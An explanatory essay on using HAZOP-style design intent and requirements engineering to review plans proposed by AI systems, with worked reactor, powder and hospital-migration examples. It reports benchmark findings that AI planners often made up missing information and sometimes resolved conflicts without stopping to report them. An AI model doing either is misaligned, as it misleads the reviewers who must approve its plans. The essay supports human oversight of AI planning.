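# How to state what an AI-generated plan should achieve when the plan itself may be wrong

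## What does a hazard review mean by design intent?

An intent statement is a written account of what a plan should achieve, what it must leave alone and what it assumes. People write it without using the plan. Reviewers need one when an AI system has proposed a sequence of actions and someone has to approve it, because the proposal itself may be wrong, and following a wrong plan faithfully causes harm. The idea comes from safety engineering, where engineers have compared designs with a stated intent since the 1960s. Their best-known method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a small team goes through a design piece by piece and asks how each piece could depart from what its designer meant it to do.

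HAZOP began in the chemical industry and has since spread to software, railways, medical devices and written procedures. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a worldwide standards organisation, published a guide to the method as IEC 61882 in 2001 and revised it in 2016. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001) reproduces the first edition word for word as a British standard. The quotations below come from that edition unless the text names the second.

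### How a team runs the study

A project's manager appoints a study leader, who should not be closely associated with the design team. Under the 2001 edition, the leader gathers at least four people and rarely more than seven. The designer and a future user of the system always take part, along with any specialists the subject needs and usually a recorder. The team divides the design into parts small enough that they can say what each one is for. A part may be a length of pipe, a signal in a control system or a step in an operating sequence.

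For each part the team states the design intent and breaks it into elements, often a material, an activity, a source and a destination. Then it applies a fixed list of guide words to each element in turn. A guide word is a prompt that turns the intended behaviour into a possible departure from it. BSI lists seven basic ones and four more for time and sequence:

| Guide word | Meaning | Example from a process plant |
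|---|---|---|
| NO (or NOT) | Complete negation of the intent | No flow |
| MORE | Quantitative increase | Higher temperature |
| LESS | Quantitative decrease | Lower temperature |
| AS WELL AS | Qualitative increase: something extra happens | Impurities in the material |
| PART OF | Qualitative decrease: only some of the intent happens | An incomplete transfer of fluid |
| REVERSE | Logical opposite of the intent | Backward flow in a pipe |
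| OTHER THAN | Complete substitution | Transfer of the wrong material |
| EARLY | Too soon by the clock | Cooling starts ahead of time |
| LATE | Too late by the clock | Cooling starts behind time |
| BEFORE | Too soon in the sequence | Mixing precedes a step that it should follow |
| AFTER | Too late in the sequence | Mixing follows a step that it should precede |

Some combinations make no sense (a temperature has no destination), and the team skips them. Where a combination gives a credible deviation, the team identifies its possible causes and consequences, notes any safeguard already in the design, and records an action and who will carry it out. It repeats this for each guide word, element and part until it has covered the whole design. The team's job is to find problems, and the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), written for developers of hazardous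 sites in Australia, advise a group that gets stuck on a solution to leave it for later and carry on.

All of this presupposes an intent, since MORE has to be more than something. BSI defines design intent as the "designer's desired, or specified range of behaviour for elements and characteristics", a characteristic being a property such as pressure or voltage. A deviation is simply a "departure from the design intent". So the standard of comparison is what the designer wants or has specified, and the definition leaves out the people who ordered the plant and the people who live next to it. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) goes some way to mend this. Its definition adds that the behaviour should "ensure that the item fulfills its requirements", which ties the intent to something other than the designer's wishes. (The second edition also appears to drop the separate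 entry for "deviation", though it goes on using the word in the same sense.)

### A reactor that needs more of A than of B

The introductory example in the 2001 edition is a plant where one pump feeds material A from its supply tank into a reactor and a second pump feeds in material B from another tank. A and B combine to form product C. A must always be in excess of B, or there is a danger of explosion. The team selects the line from A's tank through pump A to the reactor and states the line's intent at the top of its worksheet under four headings. The material is A, the source is A's tank, the destination is the reactor, and the activity is "Transfer continuously at a rate greater than B".

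With the comparison to B in the header, NO and LESS lead quickly to the explosion, by several routes.

| Guide word and element | Possible cause | Consequence | Action to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO material A | The supply tank is empty | No flow of A; explosion | A low-level alarm on the tank, and a trip that stops pump B |
| NO transfer of A | Pump A stops, or the line blocks | Explosion | A flow meter on A with a low-flow alarm, and a trip that stops pump B |
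| LESS material A | The level in the tank is low | Inadequate flow; possibly an explosion | The same alarm and trip as for an empty tank |
| LESS transfer of A | Partial blockage, a leak, a weak pump | Explosion | The same meter, alarm and trip as for no transfer |

The design as drawn has no safeguard against any of the four, and the worksheet lists them all as unacceptable. This example shows the method at its best. Half an hour with two guide words shows that a harmless-looking design of two tanks and two pumps needs an automatic way to stop B whenever A runs short.

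The entry for MORE transfer records a deviation even though the intent stated in the header is still met. If pump A has the wrong impeller and delivers too much, the flow of A is still greater than the flow of B, as the header requires. The worksheet lists a possible loss of yield and a large excess of A in the product. The header doesn't mention C, so the reviewers must have filled this gap in the stated intent from their own knowledge that the plant exists to make usable C.

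A review team may not always be able to spot an error in the design intent itself. Suppose the design calls for an excess of A, but the designer has the chemistry backwards and B has to be in excess. The team would apply the same guide words to the same header, and the plant would be in most danger while running exactly as intended. No guide word would identify that state, because it is not a deviation. A chemist in the room might well notice the error when the team discussed the consequences of "less A", but that would depend on a chemist being there.

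### What the standard asks of the intent itself

Clause 4.3.2 of the first edition of IEC 61882 describes the design intent as a baseline for the examination, which should be "correct and complete, as far as possible". It places verifying the intent outside the scope of the study and refers to a separate standard on formal design review. The same sentence adds that the study leader "should ascertain that it is correct and complete" so that the study can proceed.

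These instructions are hard to reconcile. The leader has to be satisfied about something the study is not designed to test, and is deliberately someone with some distance from the design. Perhaps the leader is only meant to confirm that a proper design review has taken place. The flow chart of the examination includes a box that reads "Examine and agree design intent", so the team is not supposed to accept the intent without question. But BSI does not specify what the team should examine the intent against.

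According to the clause, the designer develops a design from requirements that have to meet the customer's expectations, and the intent of each part comes out of that work. A mistake in the requirements, or in the step from requirements to design, can therefore pass unmarked into the intent in a worksheet header, which may then not match what the customer wanted. The clause also says that most documented intents cover only basic functions under normal operating conditions. They rarely provide for conditions such as severe vibration or voltage surges, so the team has to raise these itself.

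Later practice has not made this much more precise. *Design Intent for HAZOP Studies*, a note from the process-safety consultancy Primatech, reports that there is no universal standard for what a design intent should specify and that most texts on HAZOP say little about it. Teams often pick parameters such as flow and pressure from a checklist and treat the list as the intent. Primatech thinks they probably miss accident scenarios that way, and recommends writing out the intent for each part first and then drawing the parameters from it. This is professional judgement, with no count of missed scenarios, but the reactor header example supports it, because taking "flow of A" from a checklist would have left out the comparison with B.

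Clause 5.3 also states that "HAZOP only considers parts that appear on the design representation", meaning the drawings and documents that describe the system. Activities missing from it "are not considered". Reviewers can use the guide word NO to ask what happens if someone skips a documented step, but they cannot apply it to a step that nobody wrote down. A full set of worksheets can hide this gap, and Mocellin (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, warns that the formal structure of HAZOP gives practitioners a false sense that the analysis is comprehensive.

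Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) quotes the second edition's new wording of clause 5.3, which says that missing activities "might not always be considered". The second edition also suggests partial remedies, including some extra, non-specific guide words such as access and maintenance, and a final "common sense check" against a checklist. Clause 4.3.2 keeps its number and title. Primatech reports no change to the passage about the baseline, but the comparison covers only notable differences, so the passage's meaning is probably the same, though its exact wording may have changed. The IEC catalogue entry (2016) gives the second edition a stability date of 2028, so it will remain the reference for a while.

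### How critical examination turned into a search for deviations

HAZOP originally questioned the design intent instead of taking it as given. In the early 1960s, the British chemical company ICI was designing a phenol plant, and production manager Ken Gee decided to apply "critical examination" to the design, a technique ICI then used to examine management decisions, according to The Chemical Engineer's profile *Trevor Kletz*. C&I's *Safety first* (2016) reports that a team of three met three days a week for four months and critically examined the whole process before looking for possible deviations and their consequences. Rausand (2005) dates this work to 1963. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, dates it to 1964 and the first trial of the fully developed method to 1968.

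Critical examination is part of method study, which systematically questions how people do a piece of work and whether they could do it better. In *The Role of HAZOPS in Getting It Right First Time*, Lihou credits two ICI engineers, Elliott and Owen, with bringing it into process design through the questions What, How, When and Where, to which they added Why to prompt further thought. Lihou's own version for early design work first asks what the designers are trying to achieve with an item of equipment. It then asks how the item might fail, what would cause each failure and how to prevent it, and ends with "Why is this the best way to achieve our aim?" Answering that last question requires comparing the chosen way with alternatives.

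The HAZOP developed at ICI kept the questions about failure, cause and prevention, but dropped the demand for alternatives and turned the question about the aim into a briefing. In the New South Wales Department of Planning's procedure, the designer "very briefly outlines the broad purpose" of a section and takes general questions before the line-by-line work begins.

In one example, Lihou states the purpose of chlorinating drinking water as a result: to kill the bacteria and leave a specified residue of chlorine against later contamination. The first deviation is then bacteria in the reservoir water, and one of its causes is an unexpectedly high level of contamination. In that case, the water can be unsafe even though the dosing equipment is working as specified. If the stated intent had been "add chlorine at the specified rate", that case would not have counted as a deviation.

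What ICI did can fairly be defended, because HAZOP was the third of six stages in its scheme and other stages were supposed to have settled the concept before the team met. Crawley insists that a HAZOP is an audit and that the project team should have found the major problems in its other hazard studies, though he concedes that this does not always happen. Lihou found that questions about the concept came up fairly often during HAZOPs, but that more often they did not, especially in studies that followed the classical sequence "slavishly". Money also often limits what anyone can change by the HAZOP stage.

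A HAZOP can reveal that the procedure itself is bad. Crawley describes a HAZOP of a written procedure, done for the 2015 edition of a British guide to good practice, in which the team concluded that the original procedure was dangerous. He comments that the study had in some respects returned to HAZOP's roots in method study. This is a single case, and he doesn't explain how the team reached that conclusion, so it shows only that good reviewers can go beyond the baseline, though the guide words do not require them to.

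### Terms for reviewing a plan

When a review covers the output of an AI system instead of a chemical plant, a *plan* is a sequence of actions that the system proposes and that people must approve before anyone carries it out. The *planner* is the AI system that wrote the plan. HAZOP can already be applied to sequences. BSI includes a worked study of a powder-blending procedure, and a study whose parts are steps instead of equipment is called a procedural HAZOP.

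Suppose a planner writes a start-up sequence for the reactor described above that starts pump B two minutes before pump A. An operator who follows it will feed B into a vessel that holds no A. This is a *planning fault*, an error in the plan that does harm or misses the goal even if people carry out every step as written. If the plan has the pumps in the right order but the operator starts B first by mistake, that is an *execution fault*, a failure to carry out a step as the plan states it. The reactor is in equal danger in both cases, but only the operator's mistake is a departure from the plan.

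*Verification* means checking whether the plan meets the stated requirements. For the start-up sequence, an engineer can use the sequence and the pump data to work out whether the flow of A exceeds the flow of B at every moment. *Validation* means checking whether those requirements are the right ones: whether an excess of A prevents the explosion, how large the excess has to be, and whether the owners can accept the resulting yield. The start-up sequence does not contain those answers, so the reviewers have to get them from the chemists and the owners.

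## Why can the plan under review not serve as its own standard?

In a procedural HAZOP, the team takes each instruction as the intent. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) spells out the assumption behind this, that a problem can arise only from a deviation. The assumption does little harm if competent people have already checked the procedure. But a plan from an AI system may reach its reviewers unchecked. If they take its steps as the intent, they are judging the plan against itself and will count any error in it as correct.

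### A procedure that asks for the wrong amount

BSI's worked study of a procedure covers a small batch process that makes a safety-critical plastic component, which must meet a tight specification for material properties and colour. An operator takes 12 kg of powder A and 3 kg of a colorant, powder B, mixes them in a blender for 15 minutes and divides the blend into three 5 kg bags. The operator then puts 50 litres of resin, 0.5 kg of hardener and 5 kg of the blend into a mixing vessel, stirs for a minute and pours the mixture into moulds within five minutes.

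The team wants to find ways this process could produce material below specification, and it starts with the instruction to take 12 kg of powder A. In BSI's worksheets for the reactor and for a train protection system, a line headed "design intent" states what the part is for. The worksheet for the procedure has only the instruction and no such line, so the instruction has to serve as the intent.

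Under MORE, the worksheet lists the deviation "Too much 'A' taken". The possible causes are faulty weighing and operator error, and the consequence is that the component will not meet its colour specification. The existing safeguards are a weekly check on the weighing and a service of the weighing machine every six months. A team member, JS, is to stress to the operators the need for accurate weighing. The entry for LESS is almost the same.

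In a constructed variation, suppose the product needs 13 kg of A but the procedure specifies 12 kg by mistake. Taking 13 kg then counts as a deviation under MORE even though it makes a good component, while taking exactly 12 kg makes a bad one with no deviation. At 12 kg, colorant makes up 20% of the blend instead of 18.75%, so every component comes out too strongly coloured. Safeguards such as well-maintained scales and careful operators make things worse because they deliver the wrong amount every time, whereas less accurate weighing would occasionally produce a good batch.

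Checking the arithmetic would only reassure the team. The 12 kg and the 3 kg add up to 15 kg, which fills three 5 kg bags exactly, whereas the correct blend would weigh 16 kg and leave 1 kg over. A reviewer looking for internal consistency would therefore prefer the wrong figure.

MORE and LESS are both relative to 12, so neither leads the team to ask whether 12 is right. Splitting the step into finer elements would not help. The study leader has to confirm the intent beforehand, which would require the component's specification and some test results.

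There is one place where the team could still break out of the circle. To fill in the consequences column for MORE, it has to predict what an extra kilogram of A would do to the colour, and someone with test results for different blends would answer that the colour would be right. That person would be comparing the procedure with the specification, which came from outside it. Without such results, the natural entry is the one in BSI's worksheet, since too much of an ingredient sounds bad almost by definition. (BSI simplified its examples heavily, so the short entry is no evidence that a real team would stop there.)

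### Which planning faults can guide words expose?

A wrong quantity is only one kind of planning fault. The table below lists six kinds. For each, it gives an invented example from the same powder procedure and shows what results when a team applies the guide words to the procedure's own steps.

| Planning fault | Constructed example | Result of applying the guide words |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | The customer needs a flexible component and the procedure makes a rigid one | Nothing useful: the team judges every consequence by its effect on the rigid component |
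| Wrong quantity | 12 kg of A instead of 13 kg | MORE leads to the right quantity, but as a deviation |
| Missing step | Nobody dries the blender after washing it, and water spoils the next batch | No guide word applies to a step that isn't there, though AS WELL AS may reveal water in the next batch of powder |
| Wrong order | The hardener goes in before the powder, and the resin starts to set too soon | AFTER leads to the right order, but as a deviation |
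| Harmful side effect | Washing the blender sends colorant into a stream | AS WELL AS can reveal it, if the team reads the guide word broadly |
| False assumption | The mixture sets properly only in a warm workshop, and the workshop is cold in winter | The guide words reach the assumption only if some step mentions it |

This sorting follows from the definitions of the guide words, and nobody has tested it by counting what real teams find. It suggests that guide words are more useful against some planning faults than the 12 kg example implies. When a quantity or the order of steps is wrong, the team at least considers the correct alternative, and a knowledgeable member may notice that the "deviation" is an improvement. But the correct alternative may never come up if the plan has the wrong goal or is missing a step.

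Side effects are an intermediate case. BSI's worksheet for the reactor study applies the prompt AS WELL AS to the transfer of material A, to cover anything else that might happen at the same time, such as corrosion or decomposition. A team could apply the same prompt to the washing step and think of the stream. But it would still have to regard coloured water in the stream as a problem, and the study that includes the washing step is meant to find causes of bad components.

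A guide word did bring out another assumption in the powder worksheet. Applying OTHER THAN to the blender produces the deviation that someone puts powder A into the wrong blender. The worksheet records that there is currently only one, and that the team should review the position if anyone proposes to fit more. The team could find that assumption because the instruction mentions a blender, whereas no instruction mentions the temperature of the workshop.

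New guide words don't remove the difficulty. Qi and colleagues adapted HAZOP to systems with machine-learning components and tried it on an underwater vehicle that finds a dock by itself. They added one level of analysis for how people develop the machine-learning model and another for its inner workings. They also redefined some guide words, so that LESS can mean a smaller amount of data. Their analysis identifies causes such as missing sensor data and wrongly labelled training examples. But it is still a search for deviations, and a vehicle ordered to the wrong dock could arrive there without any deviation.

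### How often do AI planners make these mistakes?

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct figures. It tested 12 AI models that handle both images and text on 4,209 planning cases from 22 domains. In 1,109 of these cases, the model received a request and a set of software tools and had to write a complete plan before doing anything, much as it would for a plan awaiting approval. A language model then compared each plan with a reference solution and marked which of six kinds of error it contained, if any. A single plan could contain several.

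The categories only partly match the planning faults above. The percentages are the shares of complete plans that contained each error.

| Error category | Nearest planning fault | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Range across the 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, goal understanding: the plan misreads what the user wants | Wrong goal | 0.3% | 0.3–7.8% |
| E2, incompleteness: the plan leaves out a required sub-task | Missing step | 2.9% | 2.9–47.9% |
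| E3, constraint violation: the plan breaks an explicit instruction or limit | Wrong quantity or side effect, if a constraint covers it | 16.4% | 16.4–50.0% |
| E4, logic error: bad ordering, missing prerequisites or circular reasoning | Wrong order, missing step | 6.3% | 6.3–45.1% |
| E5, tool use: the plan misunderstands what a tool does | False assumption | 2.3% | 2.3–25.6% |
| E6, hallucination: the plan relies on invented facts or results | False assumption | 3.8% | 2.7–32.8% |

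Breaking a constraint was the most common error for 11 of the 12 models. The exception was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which left out sub-tasks slightly more often. Misreading the goal was the least common error for all 12. GPT-5 did best overall, with 74.5% of its complete plans judged correct, compared with 8.4% for the weakest model. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

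The low figure for misread goals shows that strong models usually understand a request that somebody has written out and tested. It doesn't show how often a plan pursues the wrong goal because the request was vague or left something out. Another part of the study comes closer to measuring that, using 400 unsolvable tasks that the model should have declined. GPT-5 declined 80% of the tasks with contradictory constraints but only 40% of those missing necessary information, where the other models ranged from 6% to 65%. Sun and colleagues observe that models often made up the missing information. A plan made this way rests on a false assumption, and a reviewer reading only the plan may see no sign of it.

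The way the study found its errors matters as much here as the rates. The judge had the user's request and a reference solution, neither of which came from the plan. Someone with only the plan could spot some of the logic errors, for instance a step that needs a result no earlier step has produced. A plan that leaves out a sub-task or breaks one of the user's constraints can look complete and consistent. (The judge was itself a language model, so some of its verdicts are probably wrong.)

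Sun and colleagues also tried using such judgements to improve plans. Three models wrote plans for 200 tasks from τ²-bench, a test of conversational agents. Gemini 3 Pro, which apparently had guidance that the planners could not see, criticised the plans under the six categories, and each model then revised its own. The average reward for carrying out the plans rose from between 0.56 and 0.62 to between 0.61 and 0.69. The share of plans judged correct under the benchmark's scheme rose by at least 30 percentage points for every model, in one case from 43.0% to 83.5%. Although the two scales differ, the gap is a warning that revised plans can improve much more on the measure that guided their revision than in what they achieve.

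### HAZOP teams do catch design errors

Many engineers would object that HAZOP teams often find faults in the design itself, whatever the definitions imply, and there is good evidence that they do. Taylor (2017), in *Automated HAZOP revisited*, reports a study of ten high-quality HAZOPs carried out between 2008 and 2014. About a third of their findings and recommendations came from errors in the drawings and detailed design, unrelated to process deviations.

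Chemical Processing's *Use HAZOPs Properly* describes a case of this sort. A client was well into designing a plant for a bio-based material, with liquid-ring pumps in the vacuum systems. The HAZOP team noticed that maintenance on the pumps would expose workers to the seal fluid, and recommended considering steam-jet ejectors instead. The workers would have been at risk even if nothing malfunctioned. *Use HAZOPs Properly* says, as Crawley does, that such choices belong much earlier in a project, but the team did find the problem.

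Neither example shows that a design can serve as its own standard. A drawing cannot deviate from itself, so a team that finds an error in one must have compared it with something else. That could be another document, or the members' knowledge of how such plants are normally built and what has gone wrong in them before. The teams therefore had a standard, but nobody had written it down.

The literature on automating HAZOP fits this explanation. Taylor raises the ten-HAZOP study as a problem for automation, and software that starts from the drawing would have nothing to check it against. In *Computer Aided Hazard Identification*, Wakeman, Chung and colleagues compared reports from conventional HAZOPs with the output of AutoHAZID, a Loughborough University program that imitates the method. They identified four heuristics that human teams used and the program lacked. These heuristics seem to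 have been mainly ways of filtering out scenarios not worth reporting, so they are evidence that teams reason in ways the written method doesn't capture, but only weak evidence about how teams recognise a bad design.

It is also unclear how reliable the unwritten standard is. Taylor's third is a share of what the teams found, so it doesn't show how many design errors they missed, and these were high-quality studies. *How can we improve hazop, our old work horse, and do more* (Pasman and Rogers, 2016) lists the choice of right and complete design intents among the things that can go wrong in a HAZOP. Kidam cites an earlier analysis of major accidents in the chemical process industry that found design-related errors were the main contributors. Evidently many such errors get past every review, although the analysis doesn't show how many of the plants had been through a HAZOP.

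So the objection depends on when the reviewers of an AI system's plan would have a standard like this in their heads. They are most likely to have one for a routine job that they have often planned themselves. A colourist who had blended the plastic component for years would probably question "12 kg" before anyone mentioned a guide word. Anyone in the trade can also recognise some errors. A process engineer can see that a relief valve is in the wrong place without knowing the particular plant, but 12 kg looks normal to someone who doesn't know the product.

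The problem is worst when people give a job to an AI system because they couldn't have planned it themselves, or not in the time they had. If a hospital is moving its patient records to a new system, for example, a database administrator might understand the transfer and a ward manager might know when staff need access, while neither knows what the whole plan should look like. They may end up judging the plan by whether it reads sensibly, and a plan with a wrong goal or a false assumption can pass that test.

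Even an expert's standard, if it is unwritten, can't be used when the expert is absent. If the colourist misses the review, nobody can tell from the minutes that the standard was missing.

### The same problem in software testing

Software testers know this difficulty as the oracle problem. A test runs a program on some input and compares the output with the right answer, and testers call the source of that answer an oracle. It might be a specification, a hand calculation or a trusted older program. For many programs a good oracle is hard to find, because people often write programs to get answers they don't already have.

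The powder example can be adapted to a program (again a constructed case) that takes an amount of colorant B and calculates how much powder A should go with it. The specification requires 13 kg of A for every 3 kg of B, but the programmer wrote the program to multiply B by four. For 6 kg of B, the program returns 24 kg instead of the correct 26 kg.

A tester who works from the specification expects 26, so the test fails and exposes the fault, but one who works from the code sees the multiplication by four, expects 24 and records a pass. If someone later corrects the program, the second tester's test will fail, and the correction will seem to have broken something. Similarly, on the HAZOP worksheet, 13 kg of powder A counts as too much.

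Without a full oracle, testers can still check that the program doesn't crash or return a negative weight, and that doubling the amount of B doubles the amount of A. These checks can reveal inconsistencies in a program, as adding up the bags can in the procedure, but the faulty program passes them all because it is consistently wrong.

Before reorganising an old program, developers often write tests from its code that record what it does now, so that they will notice if its behaviour changes by accident. A HAZOP that takes the steps of an AI system's plan as the intent is similarly good for finding execution faults, once people have reason to believe that the plan is right.

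A language model that writes tests from code alone is in the second tester's position. Names and comments may give it clues about the program's purpose, and general knowledge of the subject may let it flag an odd result. But if the ratio of A to B appears nowhere except in the faulty line, the model has no other source for the expected answer. This limit comes from the model's input, so a more capable model would have it too. How often generated tests confirm real faults will depend on how much the model receives besides the code.

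### Why the planner's own summary is not enough

If the planner misreads the request, its summary of the goal will repeat the mistake, because the planner produces the summary and the plan from the same reading. Checking one against the other therefore won't reveal the error, even though the summary looks independent because it is shorter and more general than the steps. If the planner mistook an order for a flexible component for an order for a rigid one, the summary will mention a rigid component, the plan will make one, and the two will agree.

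A summary that the planner writes after the plan can be even less useful, because it may only describe the steps. "Blend 12 kg of A with 3 kg of B to colour the component" makes the plan's mistake part of the standard, even though it sounds like a goal.

The benchmark partly supports reviewers who would rely on the summary anyway. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 each misread the goal in about 1% or fewer of their complete plans, so their summaries would probably be right most of the time. Comparing a plan with a correct summary can expose steps that work against the goal. Models misread the goal more often when they had to continue a partly finished job, at rates between 3.0% and 9.0% across the 12 models.

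Comparing the plan with the planner's summary still misses the most frequent error, which is overlooking a constraint. A planner that overlooks a constraint is likely to leave it out of the summary too, so the comparison cannot show that the plan breaks it. Reviewers also cannot tell from the summary alone whether the planner has misread the task, which is rare but may mean that every step of the plan serves the wrong goal.

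Sun and colleagues found a related limit when they asked six openly available models to revise their own complete plans. Without a list of error categories, the models improved little, and the share of correct plans changed by anywhere from a 4.7-point fall to a 6.7-point rise, in percentage points. Supplying the list helped much more, raising the share by 12.7 to 29.3 points. The list contains nothing about any particular task, so the models presumably still needed the user's request to find most of the errors.

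The planner's summary is more useful if the people who commissioned the plan review it too, comparing it with what they wanted before anyone studies the steps. If the customer ordered a flexible component and the summary mentions a rigid one, they will see within a minute that the goal is wrong, which reviewers using a full set of guide words would probably have missed. A second AI system could also write an account of the goal from the original request, though it might share the planner's mistakes.

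## What must an independent statement of intent contain?

The customer who ordered a flexible component could tell from the goal alone that the planner had misread the order. A missing step or a false assumption is harder to catch, because a goal alone gives reviewers too little to compare the plan with. An intent statement therefore has several parts that expose different faults.

Suppose the supplier of a hospital's old records system will stop supporting it at the end of the month, and the managers ask an AI system to plan the transfer of all patient records to a new system over a weekend. Its plan is to close the application in which ward staff enter data at 22:00 on Saturday, copy the database overnight and open the new system at 06:00 on Sunday. Before anyone reads this plan, the managers work with a ward manager, a pharmacist and the head of the laboratory to write down what they need.

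### The parts, with a bad and a good example of each

| Part | Bad example | Good example | Planning fault that it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Copy the database to the new system by Sunday | From Sunday morning, clinicians can treat every patient from a complete and current record | Wrong goal: the plan moves the data but leaves clinicians unable to use it |
| Requirement | The new system must work properly | Every record entered up to 06:00 on Sunday can be opened in the new system at that time | Missing step: nothing in the plan transfers records that arrive during the copying |
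| Hard constraint | Avoid disruption to the wards | Every ward can read its patients' allergies and current medication at all times | Wrong order: the plan closes the old system before it opens the new one |
| Soft constraint | Keep any closure short | Staff should be able to enter data again within four hours, and each extra hour needs a reason | Wrong quantity: the plan stops data entry for eight hours |
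| Limit of authority | Use whatever access the job needs | The plan may change data in the two records systems, and may read but not change data in the pharmacy system | Harmful side effect: a step reformats the pharmacy's data to suit the new system |
| Assumption | The database will be quiet overnight | Laboratory machines write results straight to the database at all hours, according to the head of the laboratory | False assumption: the plan relies on no new data arriving after 22:00 |
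| Priority | Safety, speed and cost are all essential | If the deadline conflicts with the wards' access to medication records, postpone the move | Wrong goal, in effect: the plan meets the deadline at the patients' expense |

The bad goal describes an activity, so a plan could meet it by copying the database perfectly into a system that no clinician can log in to. A goal should describe the outcome that the people who commissioned the plan want, which here means the state of the hospital after the move.

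A requirement turns part of the goal into a condition that someone can check, and its terms need to be defined as carefully as its numbers. If the statement doesn't say whether a "record" includes scanned letters, or results that no doctor has signed yet, the planner will decide, and will then have written part of its own standard. Software engineers deal with this by adding designations, which are informal descriptions of what basic terms refer to in the real world, according to the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*. The hospital could write, "A record is anything about a patient that a clinician can open in the old system." People who don't know the field will struggle to write such descriptions. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research, concludes that checking requirements for completeness and feasibility depends heavily on knowledge of the field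 they come from.

Constraints have to hold whichever plan the hospital chooses. A hard constraint may not be broken at any price, while a planner may trade a soft one against others. It is worth keeping the two apart. If the hospital calls everything hard, probably no plan will pass, and people will start granting exceptions, perhaps to the wrong constraint. If it calls everything soft, a planner can buy an hour of speed with an hour in which nurses can't look up allergies. (Safety engineers often derive the hard constraints from a list of losses that nobody will accept.)

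Constraints probably matter more than any other entry. Broken constraints were the most common error for almost every model in the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, and the judge could count them because someone had written the constraints down. A vague constraint such as "Avoid disruption to the wards" would have given the judge very little to count.

An assumption is a claim about the world that the plan needs to be true in order to succeed. The good example names the person who vouches for the assumption, so reviewers know whom to ask. "The database will be quiet overnight" names no one and gives no threshold for "quiet", yet a reader with no experience of overnight operations will find it plausible.

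Priorities specify which of the other entries matter most when they can't all be met. Without them, a planner that finds a conflict should stop and report it, but even GPT-5 didn't always do so in the benchmark. A planner that doesn't stop makes the choice itself, and reviewers may not be able to tell from the finished plan that it did. No list of priorities will cover every conflict, so the entry should also name someone to decide the rest.

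### How the parts fit together

In the 1990s, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out the logical relationship between such parts for software. They had been trying to apply formal methods to requirements, and by Zave's account felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood what a requirement was. "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), which presents their answer in full, first distinguishes the *machine*, which is the computer system that someone is going to build, from the *environment*, which is the part of the real world that matters to the project.

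Requirements, which they call R, belong to the environment. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines a requirement as a condition over things in the environment, so "clinicians can open every record" qualifies and "the server uses a certain file format" does not. A specification, S, describes what the machine must do, in enough detail for a programmer to build it without learning anything more about hospitals. Between them stands domain knowledge, W, which consists of facts that are true of the environment whatever the machine does. The relation between the three is:

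W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that the statements on its left together prove the statement on its right. The 1997 paper uses K, for domain knowledge, and a later version uses W, for world, instead. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the formula to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

The formula shows why a program can meet its specification exactly and still fail its users. Proving anything about patients requires both the specification and facts that connect what happens inside the machine with what happens on the ward. If one of those facts is wrong, the proof doesn't apply to the real ward.

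For the review of a plan, the plan P takes the place of the specification:

W, P ⊢ R

If the facts in W are true and people carry out the plan as written, the requirements in R will be met. The hard constraints belong in R too, as conditions that must hold throughout. A plan isn't a perfect substitute for a specification, since it may direct people as well as machines, but the substitution keeps a useful restriction. In Jackson's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, a specification may constrain only what the machine controls. A plan should likewise direct only what the people and systems carrying it out control. It can include "Close the ward application at 22:00", but "Ward staff enter nothing after 22:00" is an assumption about other people's behaviour and belongs in W, where somebody has to check it.

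Zave and Jackson also say when the work of writing requirements is finished. The customer must have confirmed that R is acceptable and covers everything wanted, and someone must have checked that each statement in W is true of the environment. There must also be a proof that W and S together imply R, and another that W and S don't contradict each other. The second proof is needed because in classical logic a contradiction implies anything at all. If W includes a statement that laboratory machines write data all night and P includes a statement that no data can arrive after 22:00, the two together imply both that every record is safe and that every record is lost.

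Even a careful proof of R from W and P (verification) cannot replace confirming R with the customer and W with people who know the ward (validation).

### Why W and R must not come from the planner

The formula doesn't test the plan if the planner is free to choose either R or W. If it could choose R, it could pick "all the steps have been carried out", and any plan would pass. If it could choose W, it could include "if these steps are carried out, every record will arrive", and the plan would satisfy that requirement however bad the steps were. A competent planner is unlikely to write anything so blatant, but it does a milder version of the same thing whenever it fills a gap in its knowledge with whatever fact would make its plan work.

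The hospital's plan is an example. This is the argument as the planner might present it:

- **W:** New data reach the database only through the ward application.
- **P:** Close the ward application at 22:00, copy the database, and open the new system at 06:00.
- **R:** Every record entered up to 06:00 can be opened in the new system at that time.

The reasoning is valid, but it depends on W, which is false. If closing the ward application stopped all new data from arriving after 22:00, a copy made after that would be complete. However, the laboratory's machines write their results straight to the database, and on the night of the move they add several hundred after the copying has passed that part of the data. On Sunday morning those results are missing from the new system, even though nobody made a mistake in carrying out the plan. A reviewer who checked only the proof would find no flaw,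 because the plan would meet R if W were true.

The head of the laboratory would have corrected W in one sentence, but she might not have spotted the fault in the plan itself, which doesn't mention the laboratory. The main practical reason to write W down separately is that people can then check a claim about their own work without understanding the rest of the plan.

W is hard to write in full before anyone sees the plan, because the facts that matter depend on the method. A plan to carry the data across town on disks would depend on facts about vans and encryption that nobody would have thought to record for a transfer over the network. So W has to be written in two stages. First, people who know the hospital write down the facts they expect to matter. Once the plan exists, the reviewers add whatever else it relies on. The planner can help by listing its own assumptions, as long as everyone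 treats them as claims to check against another source. For example, if the list contains "new data reach the database only through the ward application", the reviewers should ask the laboratory and the pharmacy whether this is true.

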